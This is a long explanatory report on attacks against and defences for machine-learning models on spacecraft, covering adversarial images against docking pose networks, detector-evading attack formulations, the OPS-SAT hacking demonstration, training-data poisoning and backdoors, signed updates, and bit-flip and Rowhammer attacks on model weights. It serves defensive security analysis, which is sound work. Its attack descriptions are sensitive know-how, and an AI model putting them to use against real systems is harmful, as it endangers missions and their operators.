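The detector examines how the pose network arrived at its answer. It uses SHAP values, which divide a model's output among the things that contributed to it, much as game theorists divide winnings among players who contributed different amounts. The shares add up to the difference between the network's answer for this image and its average answer over 1,000 reference images:

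$$f_j(x) - \bar{f}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} \phi_{ij}$$

Here $f_j$ is one of the nine outputs and $\phi_{ij}$ is the share credited to unit *i*. Calculating a share for each of the million values in the image would take too long, so Wang and colleagues calculate shares for the network's last internal layer, which condenses the image into 1,000 numbers. Each image therefore produces a table of nine rows and 1,000 columns.

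That layer appears to combine the outputs in a weighted sum. If so, each unit's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between its current and average values. A unit that averages 0.4, is now at 0.7 and has a weight of 2 m adds 0.6 m to the estimate. The table would then add little information to the 1,000 numbers, and a detector that read those numbers directly might do as well with less computation. Wang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

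The table goes to a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which reads sequences and carries information from one item to the next. In the published design, the sequence is the nine rows of one image's table. The reasoning is that an attack disturbs all nine outputs together and changes how they relate to each other. The detector judges each image separately, so it cannot notice that Jason-1 appears to have jumped 3 m since the last one. Quadir, in the university news release *Robustly detecting sneaky cyberattacks that might throw AI spacecraft off course*, instead describes the network as comparing successive images, and the project summary from Research Plus also describes it as looking for inconsistencies over time.

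Wang and colleagues trained the detector on 15,000 normal and 15,000 attacked samples, then tested it on three more simulated approaches. It was almost perfect at the attack strengths that made the chaser miss, and weakest at 0.01, which never caused a miss. The rows in the table average 99.5% and 97.8%, slightly higher than the paper's overall results of 99.21% and 96.29%.

These percentages combine the attacked images that the detector flagged with the normal images that it passed, so they do not show how often it would interrupt a normal docking. In two of the simulated approaches at the lowest attack strength, the detector mislabelled about 75 of the 2,500 images.

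For the laboratory test, a robot arm moved a camera towards a one-ninth scale model of Jason-1. The team replaced the background with black and altered the images digitally, as before. The project's executive summary, ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024), reports that the pose network's position error on the real images was about 1.43 m before any attack. This is more than the 1 m tolerance in the simulated docking.

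In a final experiment, the team used a projector to cast the calculated pattern onto the model, and the detector's accuracy fell to 80%. ESA suggests that the lighting and the camera's own image processing may explain the drop. The summary doesn't say how far the projected light shifted the estimated pose, so it is unclear whether the patterns the detector missed were harmful.

### Getting at the image

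Attacking with projected light is harder than the laboratory setup suggests. The calculated pattern brightens some pixels and darkens others, but a projector can only add light. In orbit, the projection would often compete with direct sunlight, and the attacker would need a third spacecraft close enough to illuminate the target. Satellites do closely approach other operators' spacecraft. *Analysis of the Cosmos 2612* (2026) examines a Russian satellite's rendezvous with ICEYE-X36. An attacker with a bright enough light could also dazzle the camera, although the chaser would detect that its camera was blinded.

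Someone who builds or owns the target could alter its surface before launch, as with the painted patterns on the ground. *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2025) presents a method for rendering the target features that a pose network relies on. The method is meant to help engineers understand their networks, but it could also help an attacker decide where to paint. Wang and colleagues calculated a new pattern for each image, whereas a painted pattern would have to work from every distance and angle on the approach.

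Their digital attack most closely resembles one by an intruder who can access the path between the camera and the network. The intruder would need the network's weights, a good idea of the true pose, and enough computing power to calculate a gradient before the next image arrives. An intruder with that much access may find it easier to replace the pose estimate or send false commands to the thrusters. Altering the images makes more sense if the intruder can reach only the camera's computer, or wants the stored pictures to look normal to investigators.

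### An attacker who knows about the detector

Wang and colleagues tested the detector only against the Fast Gradient Sign Method, at the same five strengths they had used to train it. An attacker who knew about the detector would look for an alteration *δ* that fools both networks:

$$\max_{|\delta| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) - \lambda D(x+\delta)$$

*D* is the detector's confidence that it is seeing an attack, *y* is the true pose, and *λ* sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying hidden. An attacker who has both networks can follow the gradient of this expression and make many small changes instead of one large one. Nobody has reported trying this on the detector. Khadka and colleagues' results give some reason to think it could work, since their optimisation attack outperformed even the repeated version of the method that the detector was trained to catch.

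The project's second scenario, a simulated landing on Mars, tested whether a detector could tell an attack from an unfamiliar situation. When the attack continued until touchdown, the LSTM detector was right 96.06% of the time. In another test, the attack stopped after 30 steps, but by then it had pushed the lander into situations absent from its training. The LSTM detector's accuracy fell to 90.16%, while a newer type of network reached 92.92%. A detector in orbit would face the same difficulty whenever glare or a damaged target produced images its designers had not foreseen.

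### Checking the camera against physics and other sensors

The simplest independent check limits how much the distance estimate can change between images. If the chaser can move 1 m between images and the network is normally accurate to within 1 m, an estimate that changes by 4 m must be wrong. This check needs very little computation and works however the attacker altered the images, but the attacker can evade it by shifting the estimate gradually. Adding 0.3 m to the estimate with each image would look like a slightly slow approach, and after 15 images the estimate would be off by 4.5 m.

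A Kalman filter makes the check stricter. It predicts where the target should appear from the laws of motion and the chaser's own manoeuvres, then combines the prediction with the new measurement, weighting each by its estimated reliability. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that feeds a network's measurements into such a filter, which also adjusts its estimate of how uncertain its predictions are. This adjustment helps when the spacecraft's motion is hard to predict, but it could also help an attacker if persistent false measurements cause the filter to give its predictions less weight.

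A second sensor can catch a gradual shift if it measures the target in a different way. *Hybrid deep learning based monocular pose estimation for autonomous space docking operations* (Khalil, Wang and Aouf, 2026) cites a lidar system, which measures distance with laser pulses, whose position errors stay below 1% of the range. At 30 m that is 30 cm, so a 4.5 m error in the camera's estimate would stand out. But lidar and radar add mass, volume and power demand, and avoiding these is a main reason to navigate by camera. A thermal camera adds less, but it gives little extra protection if its image goes into the same network as the ordinary one. A second sensor also helps little if an intruder controls the computer that receives both sets of data.

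Khalil and colleagues propose a check that needs no extra sensor. Their network marks known points on the target, and a geometric calculation finds the pose that would put those points where they appear in the image. The RANSAC algorithm tries many small groups of points, keeps the pose that most points agree on, and discards the points that don't fit. In tests on a robotic docking rig with simulated space lighting, the position error stayed below 0.30%. The check should help against a painted patch that displaces a few points. It would not catch an attack on the whole image that moved most of the points consistently, because most points would then agree on the false pose.

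The chaser has to respond to any alarm, and ESA acknowledges that the project did not thoroughly examine how. Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest slowing down or finding the target again when observations are poor or out of date, which would also be reasonable after a suspected attack. But an attacker who could trigger the alarm at will could then keep the chaser from ever docking, which would be enough to protect a satellite from inspection or removal.

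## Tampering through flight software, hosted payloads and model updates

An intruder must break into a spacecraft's software before they can alter images passing from a docking camera to its neural network. In 2023, a team from the French company Thales broke into a working satellite's software with its owner's permission. They got in through a program that the satellite accepted as an ordinary upload. Operators also upload new models, so an attacker who corrupts a model on the ground may get the operator to install it.

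### The OPS-SAT demonstration

The target was OPS-SAT, which CYSEC's *World’s first in-orbit cybersecurity demonstration at CYSAT* (2023) describes as a shoebox-sized "flying laboratory". OPS-SAT lets outside teams run their own programs in orbit, and ESA says none of its other satellites works this way. CYSEC, a security company, devised the exercise with ESA and Thales. The Thales team had an experimenter's normal access. It also had advance information about the satellite's inner workings and time on an identical copy at ESA's control centre, both of which a real attacker would probably lack.

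The team uploaded software that looked harmless but introduced a vulnerability. They later used it to reach the control layer, which is off limits to experimenters. From there they replaced an image from the satellite's camera and turned the spacecraft away from its intended direction.

Thales (2023) adds that the team had four researchers, whose access also made it possible to hide chosen areas in the images while concealing the activity from ESA. ESA's account confirms the replaced picture and the rotation but does not mention hidden areas. Thales refers to a test bench, so the team may have masked the areas only on the ground copy.

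ESA knew about the attack in advance and kept control of the satellite throughout. The team's changes existed only in the satellite's working memory, and ESA removed them by resetting that memory and restoring an earlier version of the software. ESA reported no damage and says the method no longer works. Thales describes the attitude control system, which points the satellite, as part of the payload. If the team could not reach the bus, that would help explain why ESA could always recover the spacecraft.

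Neither account mentions a machine-learning model, although OPS-SAT had one. *Deploying Artificial Intelligence Capabilities by Hybridizing a Neural Network on a Satellite* (2023) lists the satellite's SmartCam image model among successful uses of AI on spacecraft. Someone who can replace an image before the satellite sends it to Earth could probably also replace it before a model processes it, but the team did not report trying this.

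### Attacks inside NASA's flight software

In *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (2024), Thummala, Sharma and colleagues attacked models in a simulated spacecraft. The simulation used NASA's Core Flight System (cFS), open-source flight software that has flown on missions such as the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter. The researchers connected their models to it with OnAIR, a NASA tool for trying out AI programs alongside cFS.

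One model predicted changes in a lander's velocity. Thummala and colleagues trained it on sensor data from a suborbital flight of New Shepard, Blue Origin's reusable rocket. The training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the model's parameters *θ* a little after each example:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta_t, x_t, y_t)$$

*J* measures the error on an example with input $x_t$ and correct answer $y_t$. The learning rate *η* sets the size of each adjustment. Malware raised *η* to between 0.5 and 0.9 and then retrained the model.

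A learning rate that is too high makes each adjustment overshoot. For example, if a model has one parameter *θ*, whose best value is 0, and *J* is 5*θ*², the gradient is 10*θ*. At a learning rate of 0.05, every step halves *θ*. At 0.5, every step multiplies it by −4, so if *θ* starts at 1, its square passes 10²⁵ after 21 steps. The lander's model failed in much the same way. Its mean squared error was close to zero at a learning rate of 0.001 and between 1.2 and 8.8 × 10²⁵ after the attack.

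The malware did not alter the training data, although Thummala and colleagues call the attack poisoning. A simple limit on the model's output would easily catch an error that large. The attack works only if the malware can retrain the model, because a trained network no longer uses a learning rate.

The other model looked for craters in video of NASA's Perseverance rover descending to Mars. It stood in for the software that chooses a safe landing spot. Malware on the software bus, the channel that onboard programs use to exchange messages, added noise to each frame before the model received it:

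$$y_i \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the original value of a pixel and $y_i$ is a random replacement whose mean is $x_i$. The replacement typically differs from the original by about the square root of $x_i$, so a pixel value of 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 would change by about 10. Before the attack, the model identified craters with more than 50% confidence, but it could not identify them in the noisy example that Thummala and colleagues show.

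They chose random noise for simplicity and point out that changes made with the Fast Gradient Sign Method would be harder for operators to see. The experiment shows a place in real flight software where an intruder could alter a model's input, but it is weak evidence of how well a model would withstand a carefully calculated attack. Both attacks begin with the malware already in place, so they don't show how hard it would be to install it.

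### What an intruder would do with command access

Thummala and colleagues argue that an intruder who gains write access to command and data handling, the subsystem that carries out commands and manages onboard data, has little need for subtle adversarial inputs because they can corrupt or delete the model directly. Their crater attack is somewhat at odds with this argument, as is the digital attack on the docking camera, since the crater attack's malware could perhaps just send a false landing spot.

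The argument is convincing if the intruder wants to end the mission, but less so if the intruder wants the operator to keep trusting the satellite. Operators would soon notice a deleted model, but they might not notice for years that a substitute worked normally except over one military base. An intruder could therefore still want to be subtle, but would alter the model's weights rather than individual images.

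Shared flight software makes any successful attack method more valuable to attackers. Spacecraft used to have custom software, so an attack on one was unlikely to work on another. Thummala and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a target in cFS that ransomware could exploit on any spacecraft using the framework, unless other security measures prevented it.

### From training data to the satellite

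An attacker can tamper with a model long before anyone uploads it by poisoning its training data. The Aerospace Corporation's *Modify On-Board Values* (2022, last revised March 2026) covers this method in SPARTA (Space Attack Research and Tactic Analysis), a public catalogue of ways to attack spacecraft. The entry lists science archives, simulated scenes and records of a satellite's own health as places to plant false examples.

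The attacker may not need false labels. They could contribute genuine cloudy scenes to the training data that all contain the same unusual arrangement of fields, so that a cloud detector might learn to associate the arrangement with cloud. If the attacker then reproduced the arrangement under a clear sky, the satellite might delete the image.

The SPARTA entry recommends checking the data for statistical outliers, having people examine them, and keeping trusted copies of datasets and models. The training set in the painted-pattern study was small enough for one person to inspect every tile. Such an inspection would catch crude mislabelling but might miss a correctly labelled scene that contains a trigger.

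Attackers can also tamper with a model through its supplier. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* notes that poisoned data can come through a compromised AI supply chain. Buyers of commercial components often cannot inspect the code or find out how the supplier trained a model. Thummala and colleagues advise against taking open-source models directly from the internet. The most thorough remedy is to retrain the model on data the buyer has checked. An easier option is to test the supplier's model on the buyer's own images and record exactly which file passed, but this test would miss a well-made backdoor.

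An attacker can replace the approved model at the ground station. Ground systems often connect to ordinary office networks, and some operators now rent stations through cloud services. Peled and colleagues found that ground systems had become a more common target in the incidents they collected.

The main defence against a swapped model is a signed update. Whoever approves the model calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, which should be kept away from the ground station. The satellite holds the matching public key and rejects any file that does not fit its signature, so an intruder at the ground station can delay an update but cannot get an altered file accepted.

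A signature proves who approved a file, but a signed file can still be unsafe. The SPARTA entry describes poisoned models "uplinked as routine updates", which would have valid signatures. Signing would probably not have stopped the Thales program either, because it looked harmless and came through the approved route.

The update system for the Myriad 2 patches the model already on the satellite, so a correctly signed package will still produce a bad model if someone has altered the old version. The satellite should therefore check the finished model's fingerprint as well as the package's signature.

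An attacker with a radio transmitter can bypass the ground station and send commands over the uplink. Peled and colleagues report that some satellites do not adequately encrypt or authenticate these commands, and that researchers have found flaws in commercial radio modules. The attacker could also record a genuine model update, whose signature would remain valid, and resend it after the operator has replaced that model because of a fault.

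A counter that increases with every command lets the satellite detect a replayed command. The satellite could also reject any model older than the current one, but operators need old models when an update goes wrong. A sensible compromise is to require a new signed command each time operators return to an earlier version.

### Protecting the model on board

Thummala and colleagues expect satellites to keep most models on solid-state drives, which have room for them. Small settings can go in EEPROM, a slower kind of memory that tolerates radiation better. An attacker may need to change only one of those settings. For example, if a cloud detector discards images whose probability of cloud is above a threshold, lowering the threshold makes it delete clear images even though every weight is correct.

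Secure boot checks the stored software as the computer starts. A small program that nobody can rewrite checks the signature of the next program, which checks the one after it, until the system is running. These checks must also cover the model's weights and settings, or an approved program may load altered ones.

Secure boot does not protect against changes made after startup. The Thales team changed only working memory, so the stored software would have passed the check at the next restart, although the restart would also have erased the changes. Detecting them before then would require checks on the running model, such as attestation or repeated fingerprinting of the weights.

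Isolation limits which parts of a satellite an intruder can reach. It is especially important for hosted payloads (equipment or software that one organisation runs on another's satellite), because the organisation running them already has legitimate access. SPARTA recommends barriers between the payload, the communications system and the bus that block any data exchange the mission has not explicitly allowed.

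The wiring on many satellites makes it difficult to isolate components from one another. Components often share one connection, using standards such as CAN or I²C that provide little means of verifying which component sent a message. A compromised payload could then send commands to the power or pointing systems. Peled and colleagues describe an alternative in which the main computer has a separate link to each component, which makes isolation easier but requires more wiring. Neither layout protects a model from another program on the same payload computer.

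Operators can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages. Wang recommends treating model updates as auditable releases, with a staged rollout and a way to restore the previous version. For an image filter, operators could first test the new model on a ground copy of the satellite, then run it in orbit alongside the old model, which would still decide which images to delete. Operators of a constellation can also update a single satellite first. These trials should reveal a broken model, but they will reveal a backdoor only if its trigger appears during testing.

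Rollback needs a good copy that the intruder could not reach. SPARTA describes a "cyber-safe mode" in which the spacecraft runs only software from protected storage that ordinary commands cannot change. Authentication and encryption stay on in this mode, since an attacker may trigger it hoping for weaker security. The older model must also be sound. If someone poisoned the training archive several versions ago, the previous model probably has the same backdoor.

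### The Ben-Gurion risk ranking

Shigol and colleagues, at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, found poisoning to be the leading threat in their 2026 ranking. They scored five uses of machine learning, each described in an earlier publication. To the success rates of published attacks they added weights for how easily an attacker could reach the system:

- 1.0 for equipment in users' hands, 0.7 for ground systems, 0.4 for the payload and 0.1 for the bus;
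- 1.0 for low orbit, 0.8 for medium orbit and 0.7 for geostationary orbit;
- 0.8 for private and research operators, 0.5 for commercial ones and 0.2 for governments.

They call these heuristic values for comparison, not measured probabilities. When they varied the weights, for example by widening or narrowing the gap between orbits, attacks on integrity still ranked highest. The ranking therefore does not depend on the exact weights, but the weights and the underlying success rates may still be wrong for satellites. The incident collection by Peled and colleagues, from the same university, contains no confirmed case to calibrate them against.

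The weight can be hard to choose, as with OPS-SAT. ESA could count as a government operator (0.2) or a research operator (0.8). The payload weight of 0.4 is meant for payloads with some isolation, but OPS-SAT was built to let outsiders run code on it.

The abstract calls anti-jamming control and fault detection from telemetry "especially vulnerable". The study's heatmaps, which average the five highest-scoring attacks on each use by goal and by type, show the opposite:

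| Use of machine learning | Lowest and highest average risk score |
|---|---|
| Choosing frequencies to avoid jamming, in low orbit | 6.45 to 7.34 |
| Shaping radio beams, in geostationary orbit | 8.64 to 9.35 |
| Allocating frequencies between beams | 8.93 |
| Detecting unusual radio traffic, on the ground | 7.40 to 8.65 |
| Detecting faults from a satellite's telemetry | 6.26 to 7.23 |

The two uses that the abstract singles out have the lowest scores in the heatmaps, and Shigol and colleagues do not explain the mismatch. The abstract and the heatmaps support opposite conclusions about which model to protect first, so neither is a safe basis for that decision.

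Another problem with the third row is that the written description places the model on the satellite's payload, but the heatmap labels it as ground-based. The label matters because a ground system has almost twice the access weight of a payload.

The comparison between attacks is also fairly weak. One kind of poisoning was among the top five attacks in four of the five uses and averaged 8.42. One kind of evasion, in which the attacker alters the model's input, was in the top five for two uses and averaged 7.99. The gap of 0.43 is small compared with the differences between uses. The averages also cover different sets of uses, so poisoning may average higher only because it appeared in higher-scoring ones. The broader finding that both kinds of attack threaten all five uses is more plausible.

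### Poisoning a model that does not learn in orbit

The poisoning attack with the 8.42 average is a black-box attack in which the attacker repeatedly probes the model and watches its decisions. It is hard to see how this would work against a model that learns nothing after launch. Most onboard models so far are of this kind because training takes so much computing power. For example, the anti-jamming model in the ranking trains on the ground and then runs on the satellite with fixed weights.

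An attacker can poison such a model only on the ground, by corrupting its training data before launch or before an update. An intruder on the satellite can instead replace the model or change its weights, perhaps with deliberate bit flips. To prevent poisoning, securing the training computers and data archive therefore matters more than isolating the payload. If the satellite never accepts a new model, the attacker has only one chance to poison it, but the operator cannot repair a flaw found later.

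Regular updates give attackers repeated chances to tamper with a model. An operator may retrain the model on the ground with images from the satellite, so someone who can influence what the camera sees, or alter the images on the way down, might affect the next version. The operator would then sign and upload the new model as usual.

If satellites train models themselves, an attacker could poison those models in orbit. In federated learning, each satellite trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. An intruder on one satellite could send harmful changes to the rest, and a signature would show only that the changes came from a member of the group.

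Wang discusses ways to combine model changes from several satellites when some of the satellites are unreliable. Suppose five satellites propose to change a weight by 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 5.00. The median is 0.11, but the one bad value raises the average to about 1.08. But a reliable satellite that photographs mostly snow may propose very different changes from one that photographs mostly ocean, so a rule that ignores outliers could discard what that satellite has learned.

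### SPARTA and space security standards

The Aerospace Corporation launched SPARTA in 2022, according to its *SPARTA User Guide*. New Space Economy's *SPARTA Countermeasures* (2026) reports that version 3.2, released on 11 March 2026, has 90 numbered countermeasures. The entry on poisoned training data lists eight of them, including segmentation, backups and cyber-safe mode, but only one, on protecting the integrity of training data, is specific to machine learning.

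A separate SPARTA entry, The Aerospace Corporation's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022), covers poisoning an intrusion-detection model so that it learns to treat an attacker's behaviour as normal. SPARTA gives each entry three notional risk scores, marked high, medium and low. They are 18, 15 and 11 for poisoning an intrusion-detection model, and 14, 9 and 9 for poisoning other models.

In 2024, Thummala and colleagues criticised The Aerospace Corporation's SPARTA for considering attacks on machine learning only as a way to avoid detection. That was not quite fair, because the 2022 text already described backdoors. Their complaint that SPARTA neglects physical changes to what a camera sees is still partly right, because both entries are about corrupted training data and don't cover a painted pattern that fools a properly trained cloud detector. The revised text does mention models that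 operators fine-tune, and triggers in images, telemetry and radio signals.

Formal standards appear to offer less. Thummala and colleagues found that the July 2023 guide to commercial satellite cybersecurity from NIST, the US standards institute, did not mention attacks on machine learning. NIST has a separate taxonomy of such attacks, but it is not specific to satellites. Peled and colleagues write that space standards mainly address conventional software and fault tolerance, with limited guidance on detecting adversarial inputs or checking a model after deployment. They add that satellites have no universally enforced cybersecurity baseline.

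SPARTA partly fills the gap by linking its countermeasures to general security controls from NIST and ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, but engineers still have to work out how these controls apply to a model. For instance, SPARTA's process whitelist allows only approved programs to run, but an approved program can still load poisoned weights.

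## Single bit flips in a cloud-detection network

A particle strike can flip bits in a model's weights, though an attacker who can choose which bits to flip does far more damage. Lange and colleagues measured how flipping a single bit affects a cloud detector, using a type of network that their industry partners deploy on spacecraft. Most flips had almost no effect, and most of the harmful ones were in one part of the stored number.

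### What earlier studies had measured

Lange and colleagues first looked for existing measurements. Starting from two popular papers and a list of 97 publications connected with OPS-SAT, they collected 362 documents. They kept 63 that reported original experiments on machine learning for satellites in Earth orbit. Of these, 41 never mention temperature and 29 never mention radiation. Three tested a way to make a model more robust, two of them on a standard set of handwritten digits.

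The seven papers with results from orbit don't show how radiation affects a model's accuracy, because none compares the model with an identical one protected from radiation. A model that scores well in orbit may have tolerated many faults or had none. In a ground test, one team irradiated a Raspberry Pi for six hours and recorded a latch-up after five hours, but did not measure the effect on the model's accuracy.

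The review by Lange and colleagues covers only part of the field. They could not access some paywalled journals, and they left out at least one detailed study that used a real radiation beam because it was too many citations away from their starting papers. They also acknowledge a growing body of work at the University of Pittsburgh.

### Two tools that did not work

Lange and colleagues wanted to inject faults with existing open-source software. One such tool, NVBitFI, changes values inside an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) while a program runs, which is fairly close to the effect of a radiation particle. But its documentation does not explain how to use it with machine-learning models. Another group had published a version that included models, but the models were too old or written in C, and were unsuitable for a satellite application.

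The second tool, LLTFI, is meant for machine learning. It injects faults into a low-level translation of the model, so the user has to convert the model several times first. One conversion failed at the cloud detector's layers that enlarge the image. A newer converter solved that problem, but the next step produced errors that neither the researchers nor the engineers they consulted could fix.

Lange and colleagues reported the problems to the maintainers, who may have fixed them since early 2024. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overlooked something. They eventually wrote their own code to edit the trained weights directly, which is simpler but covers only faults in stored weights.

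### How a computer stores a weight

The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits. The common 32-bit floating-point format works like scientific notation in base two, with one sign bit *S*, eight exponent bits that form a whole number *E*, and 23 mantissa bits *F*:

$$w = (-1)^S \times 1.F \times 2^{E-127}$$

The mantissa holds the digits and the exponent sets the scale. Lange and colleagues give the example of a weight of 12.38249, which is about 1.548 × 2³, so the stored exponent *E* is 130, or 10000010 in binary. Changing the third bit from the left to 1 adds 32 to *E*, which multiplies the weight by 2³², to about 53 billion.

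Most weights in a trained network are much smaller than 12. For a weight of 0.05, *E* is 122, or 01111010, and single flips have these effects:

| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.05, changed by about 4 billionths |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.034 |
| Sign bit | −0.05 |
| Exponent bit worth 4 | 0.8 |
| Exponent bit worth 64 | about 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Exponent bit worth 128 | about 1.7 × 10³⁷ |

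A flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent shrinks the weight, which at worst removes one connection among many thousands. A flip from 0 to 1 makes it larger, and any weight below 2 has a 0 in the highest exponent bit. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) states that flipping this bit turns 1.5 into about 3.1 × 10³⁸, but the result is actually "not a number" (NaN), because the exponent becomes 255, which the format reserves for infinity and NaN. A NaN spreads through most calculations that use it.

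Small accelerators often use 8-bit integers instead. In the scheme that Rakin, He and Fan (2019) describe in *Bit-Flip Attack*, the software divides the largest weight in a layer by 127 to get a step size Δ, then stores every weight in that layer as a whole number of steps:

$$\frac{w}{\Delta} = -128\,b_7 + 64\,b_6 + 32\,b_5 + \dots + 2\,b_1 + b_0$$

Each *b* is one bit, so no flip can change the weight by more than 128 steps. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight stored as 85 that becomes −43 when its first bit flips. In a layer whose largest weight is 0.5, the same flip changes a weight by about 0.504, which is a large error for one weight but tiny compared with 10³⁷.

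The step size is a weak point because a bit flip there would rescale every weight in the layer. But a layer has only one step size and often thousands of weights, so a stray particle will rarely hit the step size.

### 19,800 flips

The cloud detector was a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image to find broad patterns and then enlarges it to label each pixel. Lange and colleagues trained three copies with 32-bit weights on about 16,000 images from 95-Cloud, a public satellite dataset. The copies differed only in their random starting weights. They labelled an average of 88.9% of pixels correctly on the roughly 4,000 test images.

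The fault tests used 50 of the test images, on which average accuracy was 91.1%. Each trial flipped one random bit of a chosen type (sign, exponent or mantissa) in one of the network's 44 layers and ran the faulty network on all 50 images. Repeating this 50 times for each bit type and layer in three networks required 19,800 flips and ten hours of computing.

Most flips had a negligible effect on accuracy. Exponent flips did the most harm, mainly in the first and last layers. Sign flips did much less harm, and only in the first layers. Some mantissa flips slightly improved the results, which is unsurprising because a tiny change to a weight can make the classification of a few borderline pixels right or wrong. An earlier study of a network that reads handwritten digits found later layers more sensitive than early ones, so the pattern across layers may not hold for other networks.

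A network can tolerate even an enormous faulty weight if later operations suppress its effect. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. If the faulty weight produces a huge negative number, ReLU turns it into zero and the error goes no further, but a huge positive number passes through.

The average for exponent flips combines very different events. If the software chose evenly among the eight exponent bits, only about six of the 50 flips in each layer of each network hit the highest bit. The average may look mild even if those six were disastrous, so the range of results is more useful than the average for planning protection.

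The mix of trials also differs from what radiation would produce. A third of the flips were in the exponent and a third in the sign bit, but the exponent takes up only 8 of the 32 bits in each weight and the sign takes up one. Every layer received the same number of flips, whereas particles hit large layers more often. A U-Net usually has far fewer weights in its outer layers than in the middle, so the layers most sensitive to exponent flips are probably the ones particles hit least. Both differences probably make the experiment overstate the average harm from one random flip.

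The harm to the mission depends on how the satellite uses the network's output. CloudScout classifies a whole tile, but a U-Net labels each pixel, so a filter would have to count the cloudy pixels and compare the total with a threshold. Mislabelling 2% of the pixels would then change the decision only for tiles already close to the threshold.

### Damaged images

Lange and colleagues also left the weights alone and damaged the 50 images. They simulated three faults that, according to their industry partners, are common in pictures from working spacecraft:

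- hot pixels, which are brighter than they should be;
- dark current, which adds a fixed pattern of noise;
- radiation streaks, in which several pixels in a row take the same wrong value.

Accuracy fell as the damage increased, especially with dark current and streaks. Hot pixels had a fairly mild effect, unlike "one-pixel" attacks, in which an attacker changes the output by altering a single carefully chosen pixel. Lange and colleagues conclude that radiation damage needs different treatment from adversarial examples, because adversarial training can lower a model's accuracy on ordinary images and may not be worth that loss if radiation is the only concern.

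The researchers chose where and how severely to damage the images, so the tests show which kinds of damage the network handles poorly but can't be used to predict how much accuracy a particular mission would lose. Sensor damage still deserves at least as much attention as bit flips, because reloading the weights repairs a flip but not a worn sensor.

### A satellite anomaly detector

In *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025), Greco, Cena and colleagues at the Polytechnic University of Turin studied a network that checks a spacecraft's health. They trained it on data from an electrical power system to learn how likely each combination of readings is. An unlikely combination suggests a fault. They counted how many readings the network classified correctly before a fault injection and wrongly after it.

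The Turin bit-flip tests were much harsher than Lange and colleagues' single flips, because they flipped the same bit position in 10% of the network's weights and biases (constants that the network adds to its sums) at once. For a network the size of CloudScout with 32-bit weights, that would mean more than 50,000 flips. By comparison, Lange and colleagues cite a data recorder on the Orbview-2 satellite that had over 200 flips a day. The Turin results are useful for comparing bit positions, but they are little help in estimating how often the detector would fail in orbit.

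Bits are numbered from 0 (the lowest) to 31 (the sign). Errors began to appear at about bit 20 and peaked at bit 25. Greco and colleagues report no harm from mantissa flips, but bits 20 to 22 belong to the mantissa, so any effect there must have been small. Bit 30, the highest exponent bit, was 0 in every weight. Flipping it to 1 caused most of the fatal failures, in which values became infinite or NaN (not a number).

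The peak is at bit 25, even though bits 26 to 29 change the exponent by more. This may be because those four bits are already 1 in a typical small weight, such as the 0.05 in the table, so flipping them only shrinks the weight. Bit 25, which is worth 4, is often the highest remaining bit that is still 0, and flipping it makes the weight 16 times as large. Greco and colleagues also found that flips from 1 to 0 caused little harm and no outright failures.

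A simple check can reject an infinite output and restart the model. A weight that grows from 0.05 to 0.8 is harder to notice because the detector keeps producing plausible answers. In a health monitor, such an error could cause the model to miss a failing battery or raise an alarm about a good one.

### Choosing which bits to flip

Random bit flips do so little to 8-bit networks that an attacker has to search for damaging ones. Rakin and colleagues showed how in 2019. Their software estimates how fast the network's error would rise with a change in each bit, much as the Fast Gradient Sign Method does for each pixel. It then tries the most promising flip in each layer, keeps the one that does the most harm, and repeats the search.

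An attack on ResNet-18, a standard network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing, by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. A hundred random flips reduced it by about 0.6 percentage points. The 8-bit format therefore protects well against accidental flips but poorly against an attacker who has the weights. With 32-bit weights, the attacker would hardly need to search, because flipping the highest exponent bit of one random weight was enough to disable the same network.

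The attacker may not need to know the weights. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack on 8-bit-style networks whose successful runs took a median of two to four flips. The older search needed between six and 19 flips on four of the networks tested. The comparison somewhat favors the new attack because its median excludes failed runs. Even so, the attack weakens the idea that an operator can protect a model by keeping its weights secret.

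### Flipping bits with Rowhammer

An attacker who cannot write to the model's memory can still flip bits there with a technique called Rowhammer. Ordinary computer memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as a small electric charge and refreshes the charge many times a second. If a program reads one row of memory repeatedly, charge leaks from neighbouring rows, and a bit may flip before the next refresh. The attacker therefore needs access only to a row next to the model's data. *DeepHammer* (2020) combined Rowhammer with a search for vulnerable bits, limited to those that the particular memory chip would flip.

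In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) at the University of Toronto extended Rowhammer to discrete graphics cards. They produced eight bit flips on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card, and used four of the flips to attack five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. They made 50 attempts per model and reported the worst result. Two of the flips hit the highest exponent bit and cut accuracy from as much as 80% to below 0.5%. The other two hit the mantissa and barely affected accuracy. None of the eight could reach the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, and the researchers found no flips on two other Nvidia cards, the A100 and RTX 3080.

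The attack has since become much stronger. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips to corrupt the tables that control which parts of the card's memory each program can use. This let them read and change other programs' data, and eventually take over the whole computer. They also reduced a model's accuracy from up to 80% to zero by changing one instruction in a shared Nvidia software library. This left every weight intact, so a check of the weights alone would have missed it.

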